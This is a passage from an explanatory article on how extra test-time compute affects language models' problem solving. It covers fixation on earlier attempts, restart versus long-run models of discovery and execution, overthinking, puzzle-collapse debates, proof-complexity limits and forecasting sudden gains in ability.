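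Another possibility was that the extra text in a series distracts the model. Gu and colleagues put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before the programming problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy barely changed, from 62.2% to 63.2%.

The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two solutions match completely, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.88 when it wrote them separately and 0.97 when it could see all its earlier ones. It also used fewer reasoning tokens, averaging under 2,000 once it could see enough earlier solutions.

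In one of their examples, Qwen3-14B had to find the last three digits of the number of ordered triples of whole numbers up to $3^6$ whose cubes add up to a multiple of $3^7$. The model assumed that the sums spread evenly over all remainders, which gives $3^{18}/3^7 = 3^{11}$ triples and an answer of 147. The correct answer is 735. The model's seventh and eighth attempts made the same assumption in almost the same words.

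The comparison matched the number of solutions but not the number of tokens. Models reasoned for less time when they produced solutions in a series, so part of that method's disadvantage may come from using less computation. When Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same token budget, revision did slightly better than separate attempts. Separate attempts are therefore not always the better use of computation, but they avoid one specific problem, a model's tendency to repeat what it can see.

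Accurate outside feedback also helped. When Gu and colleagues gave models the errors from every test a program failed, including tests normally hidden, a series of attempts did as well as separate attempts for two of the three models. Real users would seldom have such complete feedback.

### Interrupting a chain

Lee and colleagues tried to free a model from its line of reasoning without deleting any text or giving it new facts. Their method watches the model's internal state, a list of numbers $h_t$ that changes with each token $t$, and measures how far it moves:

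$$S_t = \frac{\lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}{\lVert h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

When $S_t$ jumps well above its usual level, the method checks whether the state has also reversed direction. If it has, and the new state resembles one from an earlier reversal, the method inserts a sentence telling the model that its reasoning is looping. Otherwise, it inserts a sentence telling the model that its reasoning is shifting and prompting it to check the new direction against the problem.

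The sentences helped most on the problems designed to expose rigidity. On altered maths problems, a model with 7 billion weights improved from 48.1% to 54.6%, and on the altered puzzles the smallest model improved from 28.5% to 37.6%. On graduate-level science questions the gains were under one percentage point, and one model got slightly worse.

Diagnosing the problem correctly seems to matter little. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two sentences so that each appeared in the wrong situation, the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 53.9% on the altered maths problems. Scores varied by about three points between runs, so most of the benefit may come from interrupting the model at a moment of change. Making it stop and answer at such moments cut its score to 33.1%.

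This comes closer to measuring change inside the model than counting the word "wait" does. But a jump shows only that the internal state moved a long way. The researchers read the text around 151 jumps and found that 73% were routine steps, such as starting a calculation.

### Search over strategies

Restarting or interrupting a model does not change the habits it learned in training. Making its attempts differ in strategy addresses those habits more directly.

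*PlanSearch*, a method from *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), prompts a model for varied observations about a programming problem, turns them into plans in ordinary language, and only then writes code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.4% of problems in one attempt. At least one of 200 ordinary attempts was right on 60.6% of problems, compared with 77.0% when the 200 attempts were based on varied plans. The paper also reports that the diversity of a model's ideas accurately predicts how much it gains from search. Because one right program among the 200 was enough, these figures measure discovery and execution but not the ability to choose the right program.

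The simplest way to use a list of strategies is to give each one the same number of attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses the useful strategy in 2% of attempts and carries it through successfully half the time. Twenty ordinary attempts then have an 18% chance of producing a solution. If the model instead lists five strategies, including the useful one, and tries each four times, the chance is 94%. But if the list includes the useful strategy only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 28%. The gain therefore depends on whether asking for different strategies brings up the one the model would normally overlook. On an insight problem, all five strategies may rely on the misleading reading.

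*HEAVYSKILL* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to choose among parallel attempts. The method runs 8 or 16 separate attempts and, when the model works as an agent, encourages it to use different approaches. In a second pass, the model reads shortened versions of all the attempts and writes a new answer. The prompt for this pass tells it to judge the reasoning rather than follow the majority, and to work the problem out again if every attempt looks wrong. That should suit insight problems, where a simple vote can make results worse.

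GPT-5 made 16 attempts at each problem in BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems. Single attempts averaged 70%, a vote scored 73% and the second pass scored 83%. At least one attempt was right on 91% of the problems, so the second pass recovered more than half of the available gain. It raised a model with 7 billion weights from 28% to 35%, although at least one of that model's attempts was right on 59% of the problems. Weaker models seem to find right answers that they cannot recognise, as Qwen 3.7 Plus did on the rebus puzzles. When Guo and colleagues had Qwen make three separate attempts without its earlier reasoning, it found the right answer on 16 of 60 puzzles but chose it on only 10.

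The second pass may be weak on insight problems, which these maths tests don't cover. If all sixteen attempts share a misleading reading of the problem, the model sees that reading sixteen times, and Nam and colleagues found that models are more likely to repeat a mistake the more often they see it.

### Human mechanisms with and without a counterpart

Each of these methods resembles something in the research on people, though never exactly.

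| Method | Nearest human mechanism | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting earlier reasoning, or starting a new session | Forgetting a misleading idea | The model also loses whatever it had learned |
| Replacing a failed attempt with a short note | Forgetting the details but keeping the lesson | Software decides what to keep |
| Separate attempts | Trying a problem in more than one context | The attempts differ only by chance |
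| Drafting varied plans | Searching for a new representation | The plans may all share one reading |
| A second pass over several attempts | Noticing what failed attempts have in common | No attempt can build on another |
| Test errors or inserted sentences | Hints and chance clues | The help arrives on purpose, often at the right moment |

None of these experiments has a counterpart to rest, spreading activation or the replay of memories during sleep, because the model does nothing between attempts. A system that kept processing a failed problem and changed its weights or memory before trying again would more closely match unconscious work.

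People cannot truly restart a problem. Someone who returns to the nine-dot problem after a week still remembers having failed at it, whereas a model can attempt it sixteen times without remembering any of its other attempts.

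## How success grows with test-time compute

Attempts that share no memory are easy to describe mathematically, because a failure does not affect the next attempt. Suppose a block of compute is a fixed number of tokens, and a fresh attempt of one block solves a particular problem with probability $q$. The chance that $K$ such attempts all fail is $(1-q)^K$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

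$$1 - (1 - q)^K$$

If $q$ is 10%, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 57% of the time, and at least one of 22 succeeds 90% of the time. Each further attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, so the failure rate falls exponentially. The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a checker that can recognise the right one.

### From one problem to a whole benchmark

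The problems in a benchmark have different values of $q$, which changes the shape of the curve. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) cites two earlier results that help explain this. Bradley Brown and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeated attempts can greatly increase the share of problems that a model solves at least once. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained how the failure rate over a whole benchmark can follow a power law, falling in proportion to $K$ raised to a fixed negative power, even though it falls exponentially on each problem.

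The easy problems drop out early. After ten attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly ones with a low $q$, so the next ten attempts achieve less. In the simplest case, the values of $q$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^1 (1-q)^K \, dq = \frac{1}{K+1}$$

Nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. If every problem had a $q$ of 50%, nine attempts would leave only 0.2%.

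Statisticians often describe the spread of $q$ with a beta distribution, whose parameters $a$ and $b$ set how many problems lie near 0 and near 1. The average failure rate is then

$$\prod_{j=0}^{K-1} \frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

which for large $K$ is roughly proportional to $K^{-a}$. The even spread is the case where $a$ and $b$ are both 1. A smaller $a$ means that more problems are nearly hopeless. If $a$ is 0.5, halving the number of unsolved problems takes four times as much compute.

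Other distributions of $q$ give other smooth curves. If as many problems have a $q$ between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, and so on down the scale, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of extra problems. Accuracy then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Experiments have shown this pattern, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives it from a model in which reasoning is a random search through a network of skills.

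If a model reads an insight problem in the misleading way on every attempt, $q$ is zero and more attempts do not help. Even 24 failures in a row do not establish that $q$ is zero, because they are compatible with any $q$ up to about 12%.

### Long runs and fresh starts

The basic formula gives the same answer for eight attempts of one block and one attempt of eight blocks, as if every block were a fresh chance. But a long run may find the right strategy in its second block and need two more blocks to write out the proof. Hasan and colleagues therefore treat discovery and execution separately. Let $p(k)$ be the probability that a run first finds a workable strategy in block $k$. Let $e(\ell)$ be the probability that it then completes the solution within $\ell$ blocks, counting the block in which it found the strategy. A run that finds its strategy in block $k$ has $K-k+1$ blocks in which to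 finish, so its chance of success within $K$ blocks is

$$s(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k)\, e(K-k+1)$$

The simplest assumption about discovery is that a run without a strategy has the same chance $\alpha$ of finding one in every block. Then $p(k) = \alpha(1-\alpha)^{k-1}$. The table shows the chance of success when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the user divides eight blocks in different ways.

| Execution | One run of 8 blocks | Two runs of 4 | Four runs of 2 | Eight runs of 1 |
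|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds within one block | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Succeeds half the time in one block, always in two | 55% | 52% | 47% | 34% |
| Succeeds half the time, however long the run | 28% | 31% | 33% | 34% |

Only the total number of blocks matters when execution is certain, but the long run does best when execution needs up to two blocks. It finds the strategy in one of its first seven blocks 52% of the time, which always leaves time to finish. It finds the strategy in the last block about 5% of the time and finishes in half of those cases, which brings its total success rate to 55%. A one-block run finds the strategy and finishes only 5% of the time, so at least one of eight such runs succeeds 34% of the time.

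In this model, restarts work best when extra time does not improve execution, because a long run gets only one attempt to carry out the strategy it finds.

Hasan and colleagues prove both results in general. If the chance of successful execution is below 100% and doesn't depend on run length, one-block runs are best. If execution improves with time, a single long run is best when discovery is rare enough. Suppose the chance of discovery per block, $\alpha$, is 0.1% and execution needs up to two blocks. Every way of dividing the eight blocks gives about the same chance of discovery, but a single long run usually leaves enough blocks to finish execution. It succeeds about 0.75% of the time, compared with 0.4% for eight one-block runs.

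In a matchstick puzzle, execution takes one move, so the choice between one long run and several short ones depends on whether $\alpha$ stays constant. If a solver becomes fixated on a misleading reading, the chance of discovery falls as the run goes on. If the solver learns from failed attempts, as Kaplan and Simon proposed for the chessboard, the chance rises. A constant $\alpha$ assumes that neither happens, or that the two effects cancel out.

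### Predicting long runs from short ones

Hasan and colleagues tested the model on 57 olympiad proof problems, 35 of them from 2026 competitions. They left out geometry because models turn it into calculations too long for people to check. A block was 200,000 tokens, and in longer runs the model alternately criticised and revised its own proof. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the proofs. International Mathematical Olympiad medallists checked 50 of these grades and agreed with 48 on whether the proof counted as a solution.

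The researchers estimated $q$ from 24 one-block attempts at each problem. To measure execution, they gave each model a correct sketch of the strategy, at most 25 words long, and ran the model three times for up to eight blocks. One problem is to determine whether there is a sequence of positive whole numbers in which, from some point on, each term is the product of all earlier terms divided by their sum. The sketch for this problem is essentially to follow the prime factors of the running total.

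The discovery chance then comes from dividing the two measurements:

$$\alpha = \frac{q}{e(1)}$$

If a model solves a problem in a quarter of its unaided attempts and in two thirds of its first blocks with a sketch, the estimate of $\alpha$ is 37.5%.

Sketches helped every model. On the 35 recent problems, Hasan and colleagues also gave each model a sketch for a different problem, to test whether the sketch's content mattered. The table shows how many of 105 one-block runs succeeded.

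| Model | No sketch | Sketch for another problem | Correct sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24 | 13 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 38 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 77 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 | 41 | 73 |

GPT-5.4 and Muse Spark solved about twice as many problems when given a correct 25-word sketch, so discovery was a large part of their difficulty. But a sketch, like a hint given to a person, also leaves fewer moves to try, so it may make execution easier as well.

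Over all 57 problems, GPT-5.5 with a sketch finished 162 of 171 runs within one block and 168 within eight, so it almost always carried out the strategy in the first block. Claude Opus 4.8 gained a lot from extra time even when it had the strategy, finishing 113 runs within one block and 153 within eight.

Hasan and colleagues used these measurements to forecast how many unaided trials would succeed with one run of eight blocks or two runs of four. The table gives each forecast's root-mean-square error, in solved trials out of 171. The simple forecast uses only $q$, while the other uses discovery and execution and pools information across problems to make the estimates more stable.

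| Model | One long run, simple | One long run, discovery and execution | Two runs, simple | Two runs, discovery and execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.26 | 6.25 | 5.61 | 5.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.96 | 3.93 | 2.83 | 2.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.40 | 3.66 | 3.59 | 3.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.16 | 2.87 | 9.16 | 2.96 |

The larger model of the process improved the forecasts for Opus, as the theory predicts, but made little difference for the two GPT models. Pooling does not explain the gain, because adding the same kind of pooling to a simple forecast did not improve it for Opus.

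The forecasts are much better for totals than for single problems. When Hasan and colleagues predicted how many of six runs would solve each problem, the typical error for Opus fell only from 0.93 to 0.86. The method also depends on someone who already knows the solution to write the sketch. To see how much this matters, they forecast results on 19 problems using only the sketches for the other 38. The error for Opus was 5.04, compared with 3.40 when the forecast also used sketches for the 19 problems and 6.24 for the simple forecast, so part of what they learned about execution carried over to new problems.

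### Whether to continue or start again

A user can apply the same model to decide whether to continue or restart a run that has not succeeded after $k$ blocks. Continuing for one more block adds $s(k+1) - s(k)$ to the chance of success, and spending that block on a new run adds $(1 - s(k))\,s(1)$. The better choice is the one that adds more.

Hasan and colleagues compared this rule with always continuing and always restarting. For each problem, they counted how many fewer runs a policy solved than the better of continuing and restarting, then summed these differences to get the policy's regret.

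| Model | Always continue | Always restart | Rule from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 | 1.38 |

Restarting was better than continuing for Muse Spark and GPT-5.5, and continuing was better for the other two models. The rule beat both fixed policies on every model except Muse Spark. Most of these differences are only one or two solved runs out of 171, and with only three continued runs per problem, they could be due to chance. The only large difference is Muse Spark's improvement from restarting.

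Muse Spark is also the model for which the assumptions failed, and two of the failures look like fixation. The formula assumes that a strategy is as useful late in a run as at the start. To test this, the researchers gave each model the sketch after three unsuccessful blocks on the recent problems. Late sketches worked as well as early ones for GPT-5.5 and Opus, and almost as well for GPT-5.4. Muse Spark solved 34 of 71 with the sketch at the start, but only 17 when it received the sketch after its own failed work. That failed work seems to have made the right idea harder to use, as earlier mistakes did in the experiments by Nam and colleagues.

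Muse Spark's chance of discovery also fell during a run. Hasan and colleagues added a factor $\gamma$ that shrinks it with each block:

$$p(k) = \alpha\big((1-\alpha)\gamma\big)^{k-1}$$

With a $\gamma$ of 1, the chance stays constant. The estimated $\gamma$ was 0.69 for Muse Spark and between 0.97 and 1 for the other three models. In the earlier example with certain execution, a $\gamma$ of 0.69 cuts the success rate of one eight-block run from 57% to 26%, while eight separate runs still reach 57%.

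Some of that decline may come from runs stopping too soon. The software let a run end early if the model found no gap in its proof in two consecutive reviews. Muse Spark ended 38 of its 171 unaided long runs this way without producing a valid proof, compared with 22 for GPT-5.4, 4 for Opus and none for GPT-5.5. Because a stopped run cannot discover anything, a false insight late in the run would look the same in the data as fixation.

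Finally, Muse Spark solved more problems in its first block when it had a larger total budget. It succeeded in 27.0% of one-block runs and in 34.8% of the first blocks of two-block runs. As a result, the researchers' forecast for four runs of two blocks was too low. They predicted 78.5 successes, and Muse Spark achieved 93. Short runs can be used to forecast long ones only if the model behaves the same way in both, and Muse Spark may have worked differently because the prompt stated the budget, though the researchers did not test this.

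### When longer chains stop helping

In the discovery-execution model, extra compute may not help but never hurts, because a run counts as solved once it has produced a valid proof. In practice, a model may change its answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling et al., 2026) measured this by controlling the length of the chain of thought, adding "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop early and cutting it off when it reached the budget.

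Zhou and colleagues tested two models on 60 AIME problems. The better one scored 28.2% with 500 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. The gains clearly shrink, but the final drop is only about half a problem. As evidence that longer reasoning can do harm, they report that beyond about 7,000 tokens the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

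However, their counts of changed answers do not match their accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens on, they list 43 wrong answers that became right and 61 right answers that became wrong. On 60 problems, that net loss of 18 would lower accuracy by 30 percentage points, but accuracy rose by about one point over the same range. The length at which further thinking starts to reduce accuracy is therefore uncertain.

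The reasoning text is more informative about how answers go wrong. Zhou and colleagues read 80 chains in which the model had reached a right answer but ended with a wrong one, and judged that in two thirds of them the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. In one, the model correctly counted 220 arrangements, then suspected it had counted some twice and changed its answer to 198.

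Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for such losses without lengthening the chains. They cut each chain after every step and had the model answer immediately. They call it harmful overthinking when a shortened chain gives the right answer but the full chain gives a wrong one. They mostly tested models that reason about images. Stopping at the first point where the answer was right would have raised accuracy by nearly ten points on average.

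A user could not stop there without already knowing the answer, and luck can also raise the figure, because a model that passes through five candidate answers has five chances to hit the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, whereas harmful overthinking was about twice as common on open ones (24% against 11%). This is evidence against guessing as the whole explanation, but a model may also consider more candidates on open questions. Simply ending chains earlier did not reduce the harm, which suggests that the difficulty is in recognising a good answer.

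Long chains are also more often wrong when nobody controls their length. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each of 30 AIME problems 50 times and sorted the attempts by length. Accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then fell. The same pattern appeared when R1 multiplied numbers of seven to eleven digits. It always succeeded on numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed beyond twelve, whatever the length of the chain. The wrong chains also tended to contain more rumination, the paper's term for repeating earlier reasoning in nearly the same words.

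Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but it does not show that length causes errors. A model that has found the answer stops, so the longest chains come largely from attempts that took a wrong path early and never left it. A run stuck at 20,000 tokens might have done no better if stopped at 5,000. Marjanović and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence against test-time scaling.

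*Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model worked on a version of the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The stack had 18 disks, and each had to move a number of times given by the Fibonacci sequence. The model considered that the problem might be impossible, dropped the thought, and then kept repeating the same line about perhaps "missing a key insight".

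It had been right, because moving 18 disks takes at least $2^{18} - 1 = 262{,}143$ moves, and the first 18 Fibonacci numbers add up to only 6,764. Near the start of its chain, the model had written the formula for the minimum number of moves.

The harm from long reasoning seems to come at least partly from the text that piles up, not from the time spent. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) also used "Wait" to keep two small models reasoning. When the models could see all their earlier reasoning, their accuracy rose and then fell, and their output began to loop. When they could see only the question, their first line of thought and the shortest of the later ones, accuracy rose higher and stayed stable as the reasoning went on. The researchers kept the shortest because short lines of thought are more often sound.

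### Puzzles with thousands of moves

The best-known claim that longer reasoning has a hard limit comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi. Reasoning models beat standard models at moderate sizes, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point the reasoning models reasoned for fewer tokens, although most were well below their token limits.

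Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that much of this reflected the design of the test. Another puzzle has pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left together. It has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the test marked models as failing these cases. On the Tower of Hanoi, the full list of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

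Lawsen is right about the river crossings. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions, and the model reliably solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The hardest cases were small ones, with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

The argument about output length is weaker. Lawsen estimates that the token limit would start to matter at 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. Lawsen suggests that these models stopped early rather than running out of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes long before the end, such as around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time and still saw failures from about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent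 Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

A steady rate of small slips explains most of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

- five disks, 31 moves: 73%
- eight disks, 255 moves: 8%
- ten disks, 1,023 moves: 0.003%

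*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a model of this kind to results on a Tower of Hanoi with relabelled disks and finds that the collapse matches an accumulation of small random errors. The model fits the original results less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves on 12 disks but got past 100 moves on 10, which a constant error rate does not predict. Developers can also work around small errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tests this on the Tower of Hanoi because 20 disks need just over a million moves.

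When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before, so discovering the method was not the obstacle. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is therefore weak evidence about whether more compute helps a model find a new way to see a problem. Discovery was an obstacle on the olympiad problems, where 25 words of strategy roughly doubled some models' scores.

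### A theory of extra steps

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, explain several of these patterns with a model simple enough to solve exactly. In it, a network must work out a set of hidden numbers from examples in the prompt. The network starts with a guess and corrects it at every reasoning step, using a rule it learned in training.

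With a single hidden number, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - as$, where $s$ measures how much the examples reveal about the number and $a$ is the size of the correction the network learned to make. If $as$ is 0.5, the error halves at each step. If $as$ is 2.2, the network overshoots so far that the error grows by 20% at each step. If the examples reveal nothing, $s$ is zero and the error never changes.

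With many hidden numbers, one part of the error can shrink while another grows, so reasoning can help at first and then do harm. Suppose one part starts at 1 and halves at each step, while another starts at 0.01 and grows by 20% at each step. The total error falls from 1.01 to about 0.06 after five steps, then rises to 0.15 after fifteen and 0.95 after twenty-five.

Takanami and Pehlevan find three outcomes with sharp boundaries between them. A network trained on too few tasks overthinks, meaning that its error starts to rise after some number of reasoning steps. That number grows as training approaches the critical amount. Even a well-trained network stops improving if the prompt contains too few examples. With examples for only 80% of the hidden numbers, about a fifth of the original error remains however long the network reasons. With enough training tasks and enough examples, the error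 falls exponentially as the network reasons for longer. Small trained networks showed the same broad pattern.

In the theory, each reasoning step refines the same estimate by the same fixed rule. This allows no change of strategy, so the theory describes how errors grow or shrink while one strategy is carried out. Its explanation of saturation does not fit insight problems, where the solver has all the information from the start but uses it badly.

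Theory also gives a reason to prefer long chains. Parsa Mirtaheri and colleagues argued in 2025 that one long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones, in settings they constructed to show this. Suppose, for example, that a task has 20 steps, each a choice between two options that depends on the result of the previous step. A chain with room for all 20 steps can work out the answer. A chain with room for only ten has to guess the other ten choices, so it is right on average once in 1,024 attempts. If the task has 30 steps, the same short chain is right about once in a million attempts.

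This is an extreme form of the case in which execution needs more than one block. Opus on olympiad problems is a mild form, since its success rate with a sketch rose from 66% at one block to 89% at eight. The theory does not apply when a long chain is stuck on a wrong reading, because the extra steps build on that reading.

### Search within a fixed representation

All the growth curves so far assume some chance of finding a workable strategy. Mathematicians can prove that certain kinds of search will take impractically long to succeed if they keep the same representation. Their standard example is the mutilated chessboard, on which most people begin by laying dominoes.

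A computer can treat the puzzle as a logic problem. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) describes the usual encoding, which has one true-or-false variable for each pair of neighbouring squares. The variable is true if a domino covers both squares. The rules require each square to share a domino with exactly one neighbour. A program called a SAT solver looks for values that satisfy all the rules. If there are none, its work amounts to a proof that the puzzle is impossible.

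Resolution, the classic proof method, has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". The proof is complete when it reaches a contradiction.

Dantchev and Riis proved in *Planar tautologies hard for resolution* (2001) that on a board of $2n$ by $2n$ squares, every resolution proof has at least about $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed positive number $c$. A cleverer order of search therefore cannot avoid this bound. The result settled a conjecture that John McCarthy made in 1964. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) reports that on a board of only 20 by 20, the solver Kissat produced a proof of more than 65 million clauses, the "or" statements that make up such proofs.

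By contrast, the colouring argument takes a few lines on a board of any size, because it only compares the numbers of white and black squares.

Resolution cannot use this argument directly, because its variables describe single dominoes and it has no short way to express a total. Extended resolution keeps the same rule but lets a proof define new variables. *Apply All, Prove Once* describes proofs that work through the board column by column, using new variables to record each count's remainder after division by three. That is enough because the numbers of squares of the two colours differ by two, which is not a multiple of three. These proofs stay compact on large boards.

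Somebody still has to think of the new variables. In *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019), Heule, Kiesl and Biere write that automated methods have trouble discovering the abstraction behind the colouring argument. They found another short argument that a computer can work out more easily, but it needs a proof system stronger than resolution.

The bound therefore applies to search that keeps the original variables, however much compute it uses. A language model can introduce new definitions in its chain of thought, and it has probably seen the colouring proof in training. On an unfamiliar problem of the same kind, extra compute helps only if some attempt produces the useful definition. The obstacle is then $\alpha$ in the formula of Hasan and colleagues, as execution takes only a few lines.

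## What this means for forecasting sudden gains in ability

A model that has never thought of colouring the squares fails on every mutilated chessboard, and once it has the idea it can solve boards of any size. Anyone trying to forecast what models will do next year needs to know how common such gains are. People use "sudden gain" for at least three different events:

- one problem goes from unsolved to solved
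- a model's benchmark score shoots up when the model gets somewhat more test-time compute
- a new generation of models does far better than the trend through earlier generations predicted

A single problem nearly always goes from unsolved to solved all at once, because a proof is either complete or it isn't. One solved problem is therefore weak evidence of a discontinuous jump in ability, which can only be identified as a break from an earlier trend. A problem that went unsolved for a century has a flat record until the day somebody solves it, whether the solver had improved enormously that month or only a little.

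### How fast restarts can raise a score

For separate attempts, there is a strict limit on how steeply a benchmark score can rise. The chance that $2K$ attempts at a problem all fail is the square of the chance that $K$ attempts all fail. Let $f_K$ be the average failure rate over the whole benchmark after $K$ attempts per problem. The average of some squares is never lower than the square of the average, so

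$$f_{2K} \ge f_K^2$$

A score of 10% can therefore reach at most 19% when the number of attempts doubles, and a score of 50% can reach at most 75%. No doubling can add more than 25 percentage points. Going from 10% to 90% takes at least 22 times as many attempts, since $\ln 0.1 / \ln 0.9 \approx 22$. Scores rise this fast only if all the problems are equally hard.

The limit assumes a fixed model, attempts of a fixed length with no information passed between them, and a checker that recognises every right answer. If doubling compute raises a score from 10% to 60%, at least one of these assumptions is false, and a forecaster should find out which.

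### What makes a score jump

Allowing longer chains of reasoning can suddenly raise a model's score if a token cap was limiting it. If every problem in a benchmark needs about 30,000 tokens to execute its solution, raising the cap from 20,000 to 40,000 could take a model from solving none of them to solving most. Raising the cap on R1-Zero's attempts had a similar effect.

A score can also jump if many problems share one missing idea and the system can reuse it. Suppose that 40 problems out of 100 need the same idea, and the model has a 1% chance of finding it in each attempt. If the attempts are separate, the model solves the 40 problems one at a time. If the system writes the idea down where later attempts can read it, the model solves them almost together, and the score rises by up to 40 points. The timing is hard to predict, because the idea has a 50% chance of turning up within 69 attempts,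 but a 5% chance of arriving within the first five and a 5% chance of taking about 300 or more. The score jumps in each run, but the average over many runs rises smoothly.

All-or-nothing scoring produces sudden jumps in scores even when the model was not missing an idea. The table shows a 50-step task that counts as solved only if every step is right.

| Errors per step | Steps right | Whole task right |
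|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 97% | 22% |
| 1% | 99% | 61% |
| 0.3% | 99.7% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 95% |

When the error rate per step falls from 10% to 1%, the share of correct steps rises by nine percentage points and the share of finished tasks by 60. The jump is real for someone who needs the whole task done, but a forecaster who tracks accuracy per step can anticipate it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

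Researchers argued over this effect in 2022 and 2023, when they were studying model size rather than thinking time. Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as three-digit addition, on which language models did little better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it couldn't be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models.

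In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring created most of the effect. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, neither of which gives partial credit. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly with size.

Later work kept part of each view. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that some abilities appear abruptly even under continuous scores, once a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls below a certain level. In 2025, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues wrote that researchers still disagreed about what causes the jumps. In one theory they describe, models learn in discrete units. In another, which two of them helped develop, hard skills depend on easier ones, so a skill appears only once the model has learned its last prerequisite.

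Forecasters found a practical way around the dispute, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also describe. They first predict the loss $L$, which falls smoothly, and then convert it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-b(L_0 - L)}} + d$$

Suppose $a$ is 1, $d$ is 0, $b$ is 20 and $L_0$ is 1.9. As the loss falls from 2.1 to 1.7 in four equal steps, accuracy goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The method works well once some models are partway up the curve. Before that, every model scores close to zero, so the data contain almost no information about $L_0$, the loss around which accuracy will rise.

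In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues briefly trained smaller models on the task, which made the sudden gain appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, this let them predict whether models with up to four times the compute would have the ability.

### Why training can jump where sampling does not

The limit on restarts does not apply to training, because training changes the model. In 2024 Anika Löwe and colleagues compared people with very small neural networks on a task similar to the one in their later nap experiment with moving dots. The networks received two inputs, motion and colour, each of which passed through a gate, a number that controls how much of the input gets through. Training pushed the gates towards zero unless they were useful, and the researchers added random noise to each adjustment.

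At first only motion predicted the right answer. After colour began to predict it too, some networks kept using motion for a long time and then switched abruptly, while others never switched. People behaved in the same two ways. The networks' switches were abrupt even though the training rule made only small adjustments. The networks had built up what the researchers call "silent knowledge" of colour behind a nearly closed gate, and it affected their answers only once the gate opened. The gate and the knowledge strengthen each other because each adjustment to one is proportional to the size of the other, so almost nothing changes while both are small, and then the change speeds up.

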